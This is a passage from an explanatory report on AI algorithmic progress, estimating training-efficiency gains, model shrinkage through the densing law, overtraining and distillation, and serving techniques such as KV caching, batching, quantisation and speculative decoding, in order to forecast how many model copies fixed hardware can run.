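| LSTM to transformer, at a stricter target | 26× | 29× |
| LSTM to transformer, extrapolated to 2023 compute | 725× | 352× |
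| Chinchilla correction | 3.7× | 3.7× |
| All other methods | 2.6× | 2.6× |
| Total, 2012 to 2023 | 6,930× | 3,360× |
| Per year | 2.2× | 2.1× |

For the compute of 2025, about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, the first version gives more than 20,000×. The abstract for the ICML conference, where Gundlach and colleagues presented the work in 2026, keeps the 6,930× and attributes close to 90% of it to scale-dependent innovations. (Because the gains multiply, this share is on a logarithmic scale.)

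### How one invention can look like yearly progress

Suppose a transformer trained with 10²⁰ FLOP performs as well as an LSTM trained with ten times as much compute, and this advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. Developers switch to transformers in 2018 at that scale, then keep the same methods but increase training compute tenfold every two years. By 2024 they use 10²³ FLOP, and the advantage has grown from 10× to 80×. Someone who compared each new model with an LSTM would conclude that methods had improved eightfold in six years, or about 1.4× a year, even though the methods had not changed since 2018.

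The measured rate depends on what the researcher compares new models with. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers. The efficiency gain of these models over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, but their gain over ordinary transformers stays at 2×, so the rate of progress by that measure is zero.

In the invented example, a developer who wants another model as good as the one from 2018 still needs 10²⁰ FLOP to train it in 2024. The model also takes no less compute to run, so the same chips can't run more copies of it. A scale-dependent innovation reduces the compute needed for a fixed capability when developers adopt it, but after that only the largest models gain anything more from it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates out the part of the first version's total that doesn't depend on scale, which is the 2.6× in the table,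 or about 9% a year over eleven years.

The switch from LSTMs to transformers can't explain recent catch-up progress. The trend lines in the historical records show the compute needed for a fixed score falling several-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, when practically every model in them was already a transformer. Something the ablations didn't test must be responsible, and the most likely candidates are better data, distillation and post-training.

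The result also doesn't show that progress must stop if compute stops growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts that past innovations mostly favoured large models, but suggests that researchers may have developed such methods because their employers were scaling up. With a fixed stock of chips, they might have looked for different ones. There may also be more innovations that favour large models left to find. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports architectural changes whose savings increase with scale, contrary to a common belief that a new architecture can only save a constant factor. Experiments on a ladder of small models could easily miss a method that helps only at large scale.

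### Extrapolating over five orders of magnitude

The estimate of 2.1× a year relies on a long extrapolation. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), the largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so estimating the gap at the frontier means extending the fitted lines by about five orders of magnitude. Over that distance, a slight error in either slope becomes an enormous error in the estimate. In the revised paper's sensitivity tests, the total ranges from 485× to 35,860×, or 1.8× to 2.6× a year over eleven years, but the tests can't establish whether the lines stay straight at larger scales.

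The LSTMs may also have performed worse than they could have, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap or even change the slopes. They cite a study of speech models that also found a steeper slope for transformers, and a study of translation that found little difference between designs.

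Old translation results allow a rough check at larger scales. In Hernandez and Brown's data, a transformer matched a 2014 group of LSTMs with 61 times less training compute, and the LSTMs had used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That fits fairly well with a gap that widens with scale. But a transformer's advantage over GNMT, Google's more advanced LSTM system from 2016, was only 9×, even though GNMT had used more compute, about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Translation is a different task, and GNMT already included a form of attention, but the comparison suggests that part of the gap at large scale may come from using a weak LSTM as the baseline. Scale-dependent gains seem well supported, though the estimate of a several-hundredfold gain from the transformer at the frontier is much less certain.

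### Retraining GPT-2

Another approach is to measure what it costs now to match a famous old model. GPT-2 is a good candidate because it's small enough for hobbyists to retrain. Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy's account of nanochat, which matches GPT-2 at about 1/600 of the cost. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for 168 hours. Nanochat beats GPT-2's score on CORE, a combination of 22 tests, after about three hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Karpathy calculates that the cost has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 each year.

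Byrnes's split of the 600× between hardware, learning algorithms, optimisation and data is his own estimate. Only the hardware figure rests on a measured trend, a 30% yearly improvement in computation per dollar. No one has tested the split by retraining nanochat with each part removed in turn. His 5× for learning algorithms and 8× for data multiply to 40×, or 1.7× a year. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, cites separate analyses by Whitfill and Gundlach of the progress since GPT-2. In both, the number of operations needed falls by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year.

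The split draws on a broader classification in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which has five categories:

- Improvements to the learning algorithm itself, such as the transformer or a better optimiser.
- Methods that make long texts practical, mainly by reducing the memory that attention needs. Byrnes thinks these are very important but can't put a number on them.
- Optimisations for a particular set of chips and a particular size of model.
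- Better data, including text written by paid experts and text generated by other models.
- Changes that no efficiency figure captures well, such as training a model to follow instructions, reason at length or handle images.

Byrnes argues that the optimisations can't drive exponential progress for long. They might make a program 20 times faster than a careless first version, but a chip can't be more than 100% busy, and a number can't take up less than one bit. When new chips arrive, engineers have to redo much of the work just to use them as fully as the old ones.

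The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, shows how large such gains can be at first. Contestants train a small language model to a fixed loss on eight H100s as quickly as possible. METR counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. That is a 31-fold gain in 22 months, or about 6.5× a year, on unchanged hardware. This rate reflects slack in the starting program more than the pace of the field. Most of the gain came from catching up with existing research. METR attributes 6.7× to techniques that contestants imported directly, 3.0× to techniques they adapted and only 1.6× to ideas they invented for the contest. One 30% gain came from switching to a newly released software library. The contest also measures minutes, so keeping the chips busier counts as much as doing less arithmetic.

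### The case for data

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in data. In his view, Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's much weaker Llama 2, and differs mainly in its training data. Developers trained early language models on barely filtered web pages, but they now filter heavily, pay experts to write examples, and use existing models to generate text aimed at the abilities they want. The amount companies spend on data makes his argument plausible. Epoch AI notes that Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data-related costs.

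Millidge suggested training old and new recipes on old and new data to see where the gains come from. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) reports a very similar experiment. The researchers took one published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained the combinations from scratch, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per model. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The earliest dataset consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and the latest was UltraFineWeb, which a trained classifier had filtered. Because loss isn't comparable between datasets, the researchers scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

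Newer data cut the compute needed for a given score by 12.0×, and newer recipes cut it by 3.7×. The recipe figure is close to Byrnes's guess of 5× for nanochat and consistent with the small gains in the ablations. When the researchers changed both together, efficiency improved by 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years, which is a third of the 44× expected if the two gains multiplied. The researchers describe the gains as mostly independent because a model that adds a data effect and a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But for compute savings, the smaller joint gain suggests the same overlap that Gundlach and colleagues found between architectural changes.

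This is good evidence for Millidge's view at small scale, but weaker evidence that the 12.0× applies to frontier models. Small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, so careful selection helps them most, while a very large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. The result also depends on the benchmark. A dataset called the Pile, which includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than the older Reddit-based one, probably because knowledge of ordinary web prose helped more on the tests. The ranking might have been different on a programming test. The Dwarkesh Podcast researchers add that newer recipes may be valuable mainly because they make huge training runs possible, since large models trained the old way tend to become unstable or run out of memory. An experiment with small models can't measure that benefit.

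Other evidence on whether better data explains most of the gain is mixed. In the literature that Gundlach and colleagues reviewed, one research group claimed a 10× gain for its new dataset, but most common web datasets were within 3× of each other. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, points out that models improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent methods do. He isn't fully convinced, because some studies of the historical records try to exclude models trained on other models' output and still find very fast progress. If data does explain most of the gain, the gain may also be harder to sustain, because most of the datasets in the experiment are selections from the same archive of web pages, and a selection can only get so much better. The experiment did not test model-generated text, which could extend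 the supply.

The experiments on language models suggest that training efficiency grows roughly 1.6× to 2.1× a year, which is below most estimates from historical records. If the number of copies grew only with the square root of training efficiency, the same chips could run about 1.25 to 1.45 times as many copies each year. But these experiments don't measure changes that help only when a model is running, such as the memory-saving form of attention in Llama 3. They also leave out distillation, which Byrnes considers the main reason running a model of fixed quality has become cheaper.

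## How small a model can be at a given capability

A smaller model needs less memory and less arithmetic, so the same chips can run more copies of it. Gains in training efficiency increase the number of copies mainly by making models of equal capability smaller, so it matters how fast these models shrink and how much of the shrinkage comes from better methods.

### Ability per parameter

The best-known estimate is the "densing law", from researchers at Tsinghua University. Their preprint, *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), defines a quantity called capability density:

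Capability density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the size of the reference model that would get the same benchmark score. To find it, the researchers trained a family of small models and fitted a scaling law that predicts a reference model's loss from its size, assuming 1 trillion training tokens. A second, S-shaped curve converts loss into a benchmark score. Inverting both curves converts any model's score into a loss, and that loss into a size. Density is the effective parameter count divided by the actual one, so a model with 4 billion parameters that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model would has a density of 3.

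The preprint covers 29 open models, starting with Meta's Llama-1 in February 2023. Llama-1 has a density below 0.1, while Google's Gemma-2-9B and the Tsinghua team's MiniCPM-3-4B reach about 3. Along a line through the densest models at each date, density doubles every 95 days, which is growth of about 14× a year. The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 expands the data to 51 models and extends it to April 2025. In that version, density doubles every 3.5 months, or grows 11× a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

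The preprint's line fits closely, with an R² of 0.912, but that figure doesn't measure errors in the reference curves. The line also describes only the record-holders, so a few models determine its slope. Using MMLU alone and going back to GPT-3, the researchers found that density grew about 6× a year before ChatGPT's release and 14× a year after it.

Some of the growth in density may come from models being trained on the test questions or similar ones. The researchers tried to limit this by measuring models before instruction training, but they acknowledge that many developers now mix similar material into the earlier stage. If this practice became more common after 2023, density would appear to grow faster than it did.

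### One consumer graphics card

In 2025, Epoch AI approached the question from the hardware side, by asking how long it takes before a model that fits on one gaming card matches the best model in the world. The average lag was between 6 and 12 months:

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions) | 7.4 months |
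| LMArena (users vote between two models' answers) | 12.4 months |

The lag is longest on LMArena, which depends on users' preferences. For example, Microsoft's Phi 4, with about 15 billion parameters, scored 57.5% on GPQA-Diamond in December 2024, ahead of the 54% that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored in June. But on LMArena it was 82 points behind Claude and slightly behind the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to optimise small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in practical use may be somewhat longer.

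The lag doesn't show how fast models shrink each year, because companies rarely publish the sizes of their closed models. The card also improved during the period, with Epoch AI setting the model size limit at 28 billion parameters for Nvidia's RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the later RTX 5090, which has more memory.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives a more recent measurement for open models of any size, which have trailed the closed frontier by four months on average since January 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. Many of these models are far too large for a gaming card, so four months is best read as a minimum for the lag on consumer hardware. Ahmad Osman, a practitioner, expects that lag to be much longer. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), he predicts that an RTX 5090 will run a model as capable as GLM 5.2, one of the largest open models, in about 18 months, an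 estimate he calls conservative.

### Training a small model for longer

One way to get a smaller model of equal ability is to train it on more data than would minimize training compute. The standard for comparison is the Chinchilla rule, which says that parameters and training data should grow in equal proportion. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) derived this rule by training more than 400 models, then tested it with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher with the same training compute and four times the data.

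The rule follows from the scaling law that Ho and colleagues also used, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. Training compute C is about 6ND, so D can be replaced by C/(6N). Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the model size with the lowest loss for a given budget:

N_opt ∝ C^(β / (α + β))

In practice α and β are nearly equal, so the exponent is about one half. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that when both are about 0.35 and B is about 2.85 times A, the best ratio is 20 tokens per parameter.

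At that ratio the two terms for excess loss are equal. Halving the model raises the first by 27%, and the developer has to lower the second by the same amount with more data. This takes 2.5 times as many tokens. The same constants give the cost of shrinking a 100-billion-parameter model further without losing any performance:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute |
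|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 20 | 1× |
| 50 billion | 5 trillion | 100 | 1.25× |
| 33 billion | 12 trillion | 370 | 2× |
| 25 billion | 33 trillion | 1,300 | 4.1× |
| 20 billion | 113 trillion | 5,700 | 11× |

Below about 14 billion parameters, no amount of data would be enough, because the first term alone would exceed the entire original excess loss.

Developers have already moved a long way down this table. GPT-3 and Gopher were trained on only one or two tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter. If the table is roughly right, developers already get most of the saving from overtraining. The smallest possible model may be smaller than the table suggests, since the constants come from models trained on far fewer tokens per parameter. *More Compute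 Is What You Need* (2024) reports preliminary evidence that performance depends mostly on total compute, however developers divide it between model size and data. That can't be true for every split, because Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with about the same compute.

Overtraining also accounts for part of the densing law. The reference models in that study were trained on 1 trillion tokens, so training a model on more than that raises its measured density. By the constants above, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens would have a density of about 3 even if its methods and data were no better than the reference models'. Most of the 30-fold rise since Llama-1 has other causes, and the preprint attributes much of it to better data. But training on more tokens takes more compute, so a density growing 11× a year doesn't mean that methods are improving 11× a year.

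### Learning from a larger model

Distillation is the other main way to make small models better. The developer has a large "teacher" model answer many prompts, discards the poor answers, and trains a small "student" model to reproduce the rest. If the developer has access to the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, the student can learn from those too. They provide more information than the single token that came next in a document.

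In Epoch AI's data on consumer-sized models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 33 billion parameters, scored 47% on GPQA-Diamond in September 2024. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a model of the same size and design, trained on the outputs of its much larger R1, that scored 62%. By May 2025, a model with 8 billion parameters, based on the newer Qwen3 and also trained on a larger model's outputs, scored 61%. The size needed for that score had fallen fourfold in four months. The January model uses more compute per answer than Qwen2.5, though, because it learned from R1 to reason at length and so writes many more tokens. The 8-billion-parameter model also started from a better base model.

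The densing law preprint reports that, among several models developers made by distilling or pruning a larger one (pruning removes the less useful parts of a network), only Gemma-2-9B was denser than its parent. The researchers suspect that the others had too little training. This is weak evidence against distillation because it compares a student with its teacher. Measuring what distillation adds would require comparing the student with a model of the same size trained without a teacher.

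Distillation needs a teacher that can already do what the student is learning, so it speeds up catch-up progress much more than progress at the frontier. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes uses it to explain most of the yearly gain of about 3× in running efficiency that Gundlach and colleagues estimate from prices. In his account, as the largest models improve, their students improve too and reach levels of ability that used to require a bigger model. He hasn't tested this explanation, but it matters for forecasts that hold the number of chips fixed. If developers could no longer train larger teachers, students would catch up with the existing ones and this source of gains would shrink. It might not disappear, because developers can also train a model to quickly give answers that it or another model reaches only after long reasoning.

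### Converting training gains into copies

By the square-root rule, methods that cut the training compute for some ability to a third make the model √3, or about 1.7, times smaller, so the same chips can run about 1.7 times as many copies. (This leaves aside changes in how many tokens the model writes.)

The rule assumes that new methods improve the use of parameters and data equally. Ho and colleagues model progress as making each parameter worth p old ones and each token worth q old ones, so the training gain is p × q. To reach the old loss with the least training compute, the developer needs 1/p as many parameters and 1/q as many tokens. A threefold gain therefore shrinks the model threefold if it comes entirely from p, by the rule's 1.7× if p and q are equal, and not at all if it comes entirely from q.

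*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the more generous assumption that running costs very roughly halve when effective training compute doubles. This could hold even when p and q are equal, if the developer keeps the training budget unchanged and uses the saving to overtrain a smaller model. How much smaller the model can be depends on how much the developer already overtrains. If the developer has been following the Chinchilla rule, a threefold gain in methods would allow a model about 6 times smaller, but most of that reduction comes from starting to overtrain, which can happen only once. If the developer already trains on 1,300 tokens per parameter, the same gain would allow a model about 2.2 times smaller.

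The assumption has some other support. Epoch AI estimates that a tenfold increase in training compute can replace roughly a tenfold increase in running compute, though with substantial uncertainty and only over a few orders of magnitude. The estimate covers more than model size, because a better-trained model may also need fewer attempts at a problem or less reasoning before it answers. So a one-for-one exchange is plausible for the total running compute a task needs over a limited range, but much less plausible for the number of parameters over many years.

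In the essay, effective training compute grows by more than 10× a year because developers use 4.5× as much physical compute each year and methods improve about 3×. On a fixed stock of chips, only the improvement in methods counts, so the number of copies would grow by something like 1.7× to 3× a year, with the one-for-one rule giving the 3×. Both figures are well short of the 11× in the densing law.

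### Facts and long tasks

All of this assumes that the smaller model is as capable as the larger one, which usually isn't true for factual knowledge. A model can work out the answer to an algebra problem, but it has to store the year a particular university opened. Earlier research estimated that language models can store about 2 to 4 bits per parameter, and a founding year takes about 9 bits.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested whether newer models store more facts for their size, using 1,400 questions on subjects ranging from famous composers to obscure computer scientists. If the densing law applied to such facts, the score of a model of fixed size would rise by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Across 100 open models, it rose by about 0.1 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Benjamin and Lawrence reran the analysis and found that at least 9%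 of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. They also distrust Li's size estimates for closed models. They still found a flat trend in every check they made, but they add that this doesn't refute the densing law for reasoning or programming, where models of a given size have improved a great deal.

For jobs that depend on broad knowledge, the number of copies may grow much more slowly than reasoning benchmarks suggest. A mixture-of-experts design helps only partly. Li finds that total parameters predict factual recall better than active parameters do, so such a model can do less arithmetic but still has to keep all its parameters in memory. A small model can look facts up instead, but it then has to read more tokens.

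Long tasks can also expose differences that short tests miss. A model that gets 99% of steps right and one that gets 98% right score almost the same on single questions. If a job takes 50 steps and any mistake ruins it, the first model finishes 61% of the time and the second 36%. Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, so this exaggerates the difference, but small models seem to trail on longer work. The technology blog Neoteric (2026) reports that in April 2026 Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, which fits on one card, scored 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.6%. The small model failed nearly twice as often, though the gap had narrowed from more than 25 points a year earlier.

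Long tasks also need more memory. Epoch AI's limit of 40 billion parameters for the RTX 5090 assumes that the model handles about 8,000 tokens at a time, which requires storing about 6.6 gigabytes of intermediate results. At 20,000 tokens, a typical output length for some reasoning models in 2025, these results take up about 15 gigabytes. That leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters, unless engineers find a way to store the results more compactly.

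## Techniques that let one chip serve more copies

Memory limits data centres as well as gaming cards. How many copies a chip can run depends heavily on the serving software, which schedules requests and manages the chip's memory. Engineers can test this software by running the same model on the same chips before and after a change, which gives much clearer evidence than the historical records of trained models. But each result holds for only one model, one chip and one kind of work.

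### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

A model handles a request in two stages, prefill and decode. In prefill it reads the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can process thousands of them together and keep its arithmetic units busy. In decode it writes the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before.

Decode is slow because the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again for every token. A dense model with 70 billion parameters, at 16 bits (two bytes) each, has 140 GB of weights (the stored parameters). Suppose it runs on eight chips that can together read 32 trillion bytes and perform 8,000 trillion operations a second. Reading the weights once takes 4.4 milliseconds, while computing one token, at two operations per parameter, takes less than 0.02 milliseconds. The arithmetic units are therefore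 idle more than 99% of the time, and a single user gets at most about 230 tokens a second.

Batching makes use of the idle time. If 50 users are waiting for their next token, the chips read the weights once and apply them to all 50. Reading them still takes 4.4 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes only 0.9, so total output rises almost 50-fold. Counting only the weights, this works up to about 250 users, at which point the arithmetic takes as long as the reading.

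Large batches usually make each user wait longer for each token, though. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, from a research firm that runs a public serving benchmark, describes a set-up in which raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each chip's output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens a second. The number of copies running at once falls about 300-fold, because the chip produces 30 times fewer tokens a second and each copy uses them ten times as fast. A count of copies per chip therefore means little without a stated speed per user. Comparisons between chips also depend on that speed. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX v2* reports that, at 75 tokens a second per user, a rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips delivers up to 55 times as much output as the older H100.

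*Inference economics of language models* (2025) models this trade-off mathematically. The model includes fixed delays and limits on arithmetic, memory traffic and the network between chips. The paper uses it to search for the batch size and division of work that give the highest speed at each cost.

The fixed delays matter most for small batches. SemiAnalysis calculates that eight B200 chips with four-bit weights could write about 3,000 tokens a second for one user of GLM-5, a large Chinese model, if memory traffic were the only limit. The fastest conventional software reached 256. Starting and synchronising thousands of small programs, one after another, takes much of the time. A newer engine called TileRT merges them into a single program that runs continuously. It reached 494 tokens a second with eight-bit weights, which halve the speed that memory traffic allows. But TileRT serves one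 user at a time, so it does less work per chip than a conventional system.

### The attention cache

Users in a batch share the weights, but each needs separate memory for attention. To avoid repeating old calculations, the system stores two lists of numbers for every earlier token in every layer. The key is what attention compares the new token with, and the value is the information it passes on. Together they form the attention cache, or KV cache. Attention runs as several parallel "heads", and in the original transformer every head has its own keys and values. The size of the cache is:

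Cache per session (bytes) = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × bytes per number

The factor of 2 counts the key and the value. The number of sessions that fit is the memory left after loading the weights, divided by the cache per session.

Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers and a head size of 128, and runs on eight 80 GB chips, for 640 GB in total. Each session is 32,768 tokens long. With 64 key-value heads at 16 bits, the key-value cache takes 2 × 80 × 64 × 128 × 2 bytes per token, or about 2.6 MB, and a full session takes 86 GB.

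| Design | Weights | Cache per session | Sessions that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 key-value heads, 16 bits | 140 GB | 85.9 GB | 5 |
| 8 key-value heads, 16 bits | 140 GB | 10.7 GB | 46 |
| 8 key-value heads, 8-bit weights and cache | 70 GB | 5.4 GB | 106 |

This calculation covers only memory, and it leaves no room for anything else the chips have to store. Speed also depends on the cache, because at each step the chips must read every session's cache as well as the weights. When the memory is nearly full, they read up to 640 GB per step, which takes 20 milliseconds at the speed assumed earlier. Each session then gets roughly 50 tokens a second in all three rows, so in this example total output rises nearly in proportion to the number of sessions.

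Agents need much longer sessions than this. In the recorded programming sessions that SemiAnalysis uses for its newer tests, the median input is 140,000 tokens. At that length, the number of sessions in the second row falls from 46 to 10.

Going from 64 key-value heads to 8 is an example of grouped-query attention (GQA), in which several heads share one set of keys and values. A more extreme version, multi-query attention, came first, in 2019. All the heads shared a single set, which made long texts practical but lowered the quality of the output. GQA followed in 2023 as a compromise, and in 2024 DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention (MLA), which stores a compressed summary that the heads can use to reconstruct their keys and values. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, these later designs restored most of the lost quality and kept the cache small.

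The best design depends on the workload. MLA reduces the work in decode but adds computation in prefill, so it suits a model that reasons at length about a short question much better than an agent that reads far more than it writes. SemiAnalysis reports that most of the leading open models in August 2026 used variants of GQA, though Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was an exception.

Kimi K3 saves memory in another way, by using linear attention in some of its layers. Linear attention replaces the growing list of keys and values with a fixed-size summary. Moonshot's earlier experiments favoured three such layers for every layer of full attention. The model keeps some full layers because linear attention is usually worse at recalling details from far back. The memory saving is smaller in practice than in theory, because systems save extra copies of the summary so that they can resume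 from an earlier point in the text.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from April 2026, uses a new attention design. With a million tokens of text, it needs 27% of the arithmetic per token and 10% of the cache that its predecessor needed, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Beats Everyone To DeepSeek V4 With Day-0 Blackwell Support*. The saving matters much less for short texts, and updating the serving software can't provide it, because the developer has to train a model with the new design.

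### Mixture-of-experts models

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a mixture-of-experts model, uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters, or about 3%, for each token. But all the parameters have to be in memory, and even at four bits each they take up 800 GB, more than the eight chips in the example can hold.

The saving in memory traffic also shrinks as the batch grows, because different tokens need different experts. If each token used a random 3% of the weights, a batch of 100 tokens would need about 95% of them. Operators compensate by spreading the experts over many chips, so that each chip holds only a few experts and applies them to tokens from a much larger pool of users. NVIDIA calls this wide expert parallelism. It requires fast connections, because the chips constantly send tokens to one another.

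In the April 2026 round of MLPerf, a set of standard tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons, each GB300 chip produced 9,821 tokens a second with DeepSeek-R1 and 271 with Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, about 11 times fewer than Llama uses. The 36-fold difference in speed overstates the benefit of this design, because much of the rest probably comes from differences between the tests. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* lists long documents for Llama and maths, science and programming questions for DeepSeek.

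A mixture-of-experts model also tends to do worse than a dense model with the same total number of parameters, so the fair comparison is with a smaller dense model of equal ability. That narrows the gap further.

### Fewer bits per number

Quantisation means storing each number in fewer bits. This saves memory and memory traffic, and it also saves arithmetic time on chips with circuits for low-precision numbers. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the size of the weights. DeepSeek released V4-Pro with its experts at 4 bits and its attention layers at 8.

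Lower precision introduces rounding error, which can reduce a model's accuracy. MLPerf limits this loss by requiring a submitted model to keep at least 99% of the accuracy it has at higher precision. NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* gives the reference score for DeepSeek-R1 as 81.9%, so a submission may lose about 0.8 percentage points. That loss is small on a single question, but it could matter more for an agent that takes hundreds of steps.

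In SemiAnalysis' tests of GLM-5 with long prompts, the fastest conventional result was 181 tokens a second per user at four bits and 114 at eight bits. That gain of 1.6× is less than the 2× one might expect from halving the size of the numbers, and some of it may come from the four-bit system's faster connections between chips.

Engineers can also use fewer bits for the intermediate results that pass between layers. In 2026 the developers of SGLang, a widely used open serving program, added an option to cut the results entering DeepSeek-V4's experts from eight bits to four. PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek V4 on GB300 with SGLang* calls the loss of accuracy negligible but doesn't give a figure.

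### Wasting less memory and time

Early serving programs set aside enough memory for the longest session a user might need. If the sessions in the example averaged 8,192 tokens but the program reserved space for 32,768, three quarters of the cache memory would be empty. With paged memory, the program allocates small blocks as each session grows, much as an operating system does for ordinary programs. This would raise the number of sessions from 46 to about 186. Researchers at Berkeley introduced the method in 2023 with vLLM, another open serving program.

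Continuous batching, which dates from 2022, similarly reduces wasted time. Older programs started a batch of requests together and accepted new ones only when the longest answer was complete. If answers averaged 500 tokens and the longest took 2,000, three quarters of the places in the batch were empty on average. With continuous batching, a new request starts as soon as an answer ends and frees a place. Neither method changes the model's calculations, so neither reduces quality.

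Good serving programs have had both for years, so recent tests show their value mostly in programs that lacked one of them. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) describes one such program, ATOM, from the chip company AMD. When DeepSeek-V4 came out, ATOM had room for only one session's cache, so it could serve only one user at a time. After AMD's engineers added batching, it could serve up to 512 at once.

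Mature programs still have some waste to remove. Some of DeepSeek-V4's attention uses only recent tokens, so the system can discard the cache for older ones. SGLang at first reserved more memory for this cache than it needed. According to PyTorch, accounting for this memory more accurately allowed much larger batches before memory ran out.

Reusing the cache can also greatly reduce the computation agents need. At each step, an agent sends the model its whole history again with a little new text at the end. If the system has kept the cache from the previous step, it only has to read the new text. SemiAnalysis calculates that in its recorded programming sessions, a perfect system could reuse 99.2% of the typical input, which would leave about 1,100 tokens to read in a prompt of 140,000.

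The system has to store the agent's cache while the agent waits for a program to run or a web page to load. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX InferenceXv3* explains that long conversations strain the chips' own memory, so operators move caches to the server's ordinary memory or to disks and back. An idle agent then takes up less of the chips' memory, though moving its cache takes time.

### Guessing several tokens ahead

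Speculative decoding uses the arithmetic capacity that decode leaves idle. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, much as it would read a prompt. The large model keeps the drafted tokens that come before the first one it rejects, and replaces that one with its own. Google researchers described the method in 2022. With the right rule for accepting tokens, the output follows exactly the same probabilities as the large model's own, so quality does not drop. Some newer models include their own drafting component, called multi-token prediction.

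If the large model accepts each drafted token with probability a, independently of the others, and the small one drafts k tokens at a time, then:

Average tokens per pass = (1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

NVIDIA's version for DeepSeek-R1 drafts up to three tokens. PyTorch describes a test run of DeepSeek-V4 in which the acceptance rate rose from 0.57 to 0.70 after engineers fixed a line of code that had been corrupting the calculations. With three drafted tokens, that increase would raise output from 2.1 to 2.5 tokens per pass.

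Turning on speculative decoding between two measurements can inflate the apparent rate of progress. PyTorch reports that SGLang's output on GB300 chips rose fivefold between April and June 2026, from about 2,200 to 11,200 tokens a second per chip, at about 50 tokens a second per user. But only the June figure uses speculative decoding. Output rose 2.1× when neither measurement used it (at 40 tokens a second per user) and 2.6× when both did (at 80), so much of the fivefold gain seems to come from turning it on.

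Speculative decoding helps only if the chip has arithmetic capacity to spare. In a large batch the chip has none, so every rejected draft wastes computation that could have served another user. Shan and colleagues found that on AMD's chips the method increased output several-fold at high speeds per user but tended to reduce it in the largest batches. An operator who wants to run as many copies as possible, even slow ones, might do better without it.

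### Shorter reasoning

The methods so far reduce the chip time each token takes. Developers can also train models to reach an answer in fewer tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens at its high reasoning setting. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million at its low setting, 8.6 times fewer.

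The cost fell only about threefold, because GPT-5.2's price per token was higher. GPT-5.2 may well be a larger model that uses more computation per token, in which case the saving in computation is also much smaller than 8.6×. Epoch AI gives Anthropic's Claude as another example, since its reasoning became much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

Shorter reasoning mainly lets each copy finish its job sooner, so the same chips complete more jobs in a day. It also frees some memory, so if the sessions in the example were half as long, 93 would fit instead of 46. The main risk is that a model trained to be brief may stop too early on problems that need many steps, and an unchanged score on one benchmark can't rule that out.

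### Why the gains don't multiply

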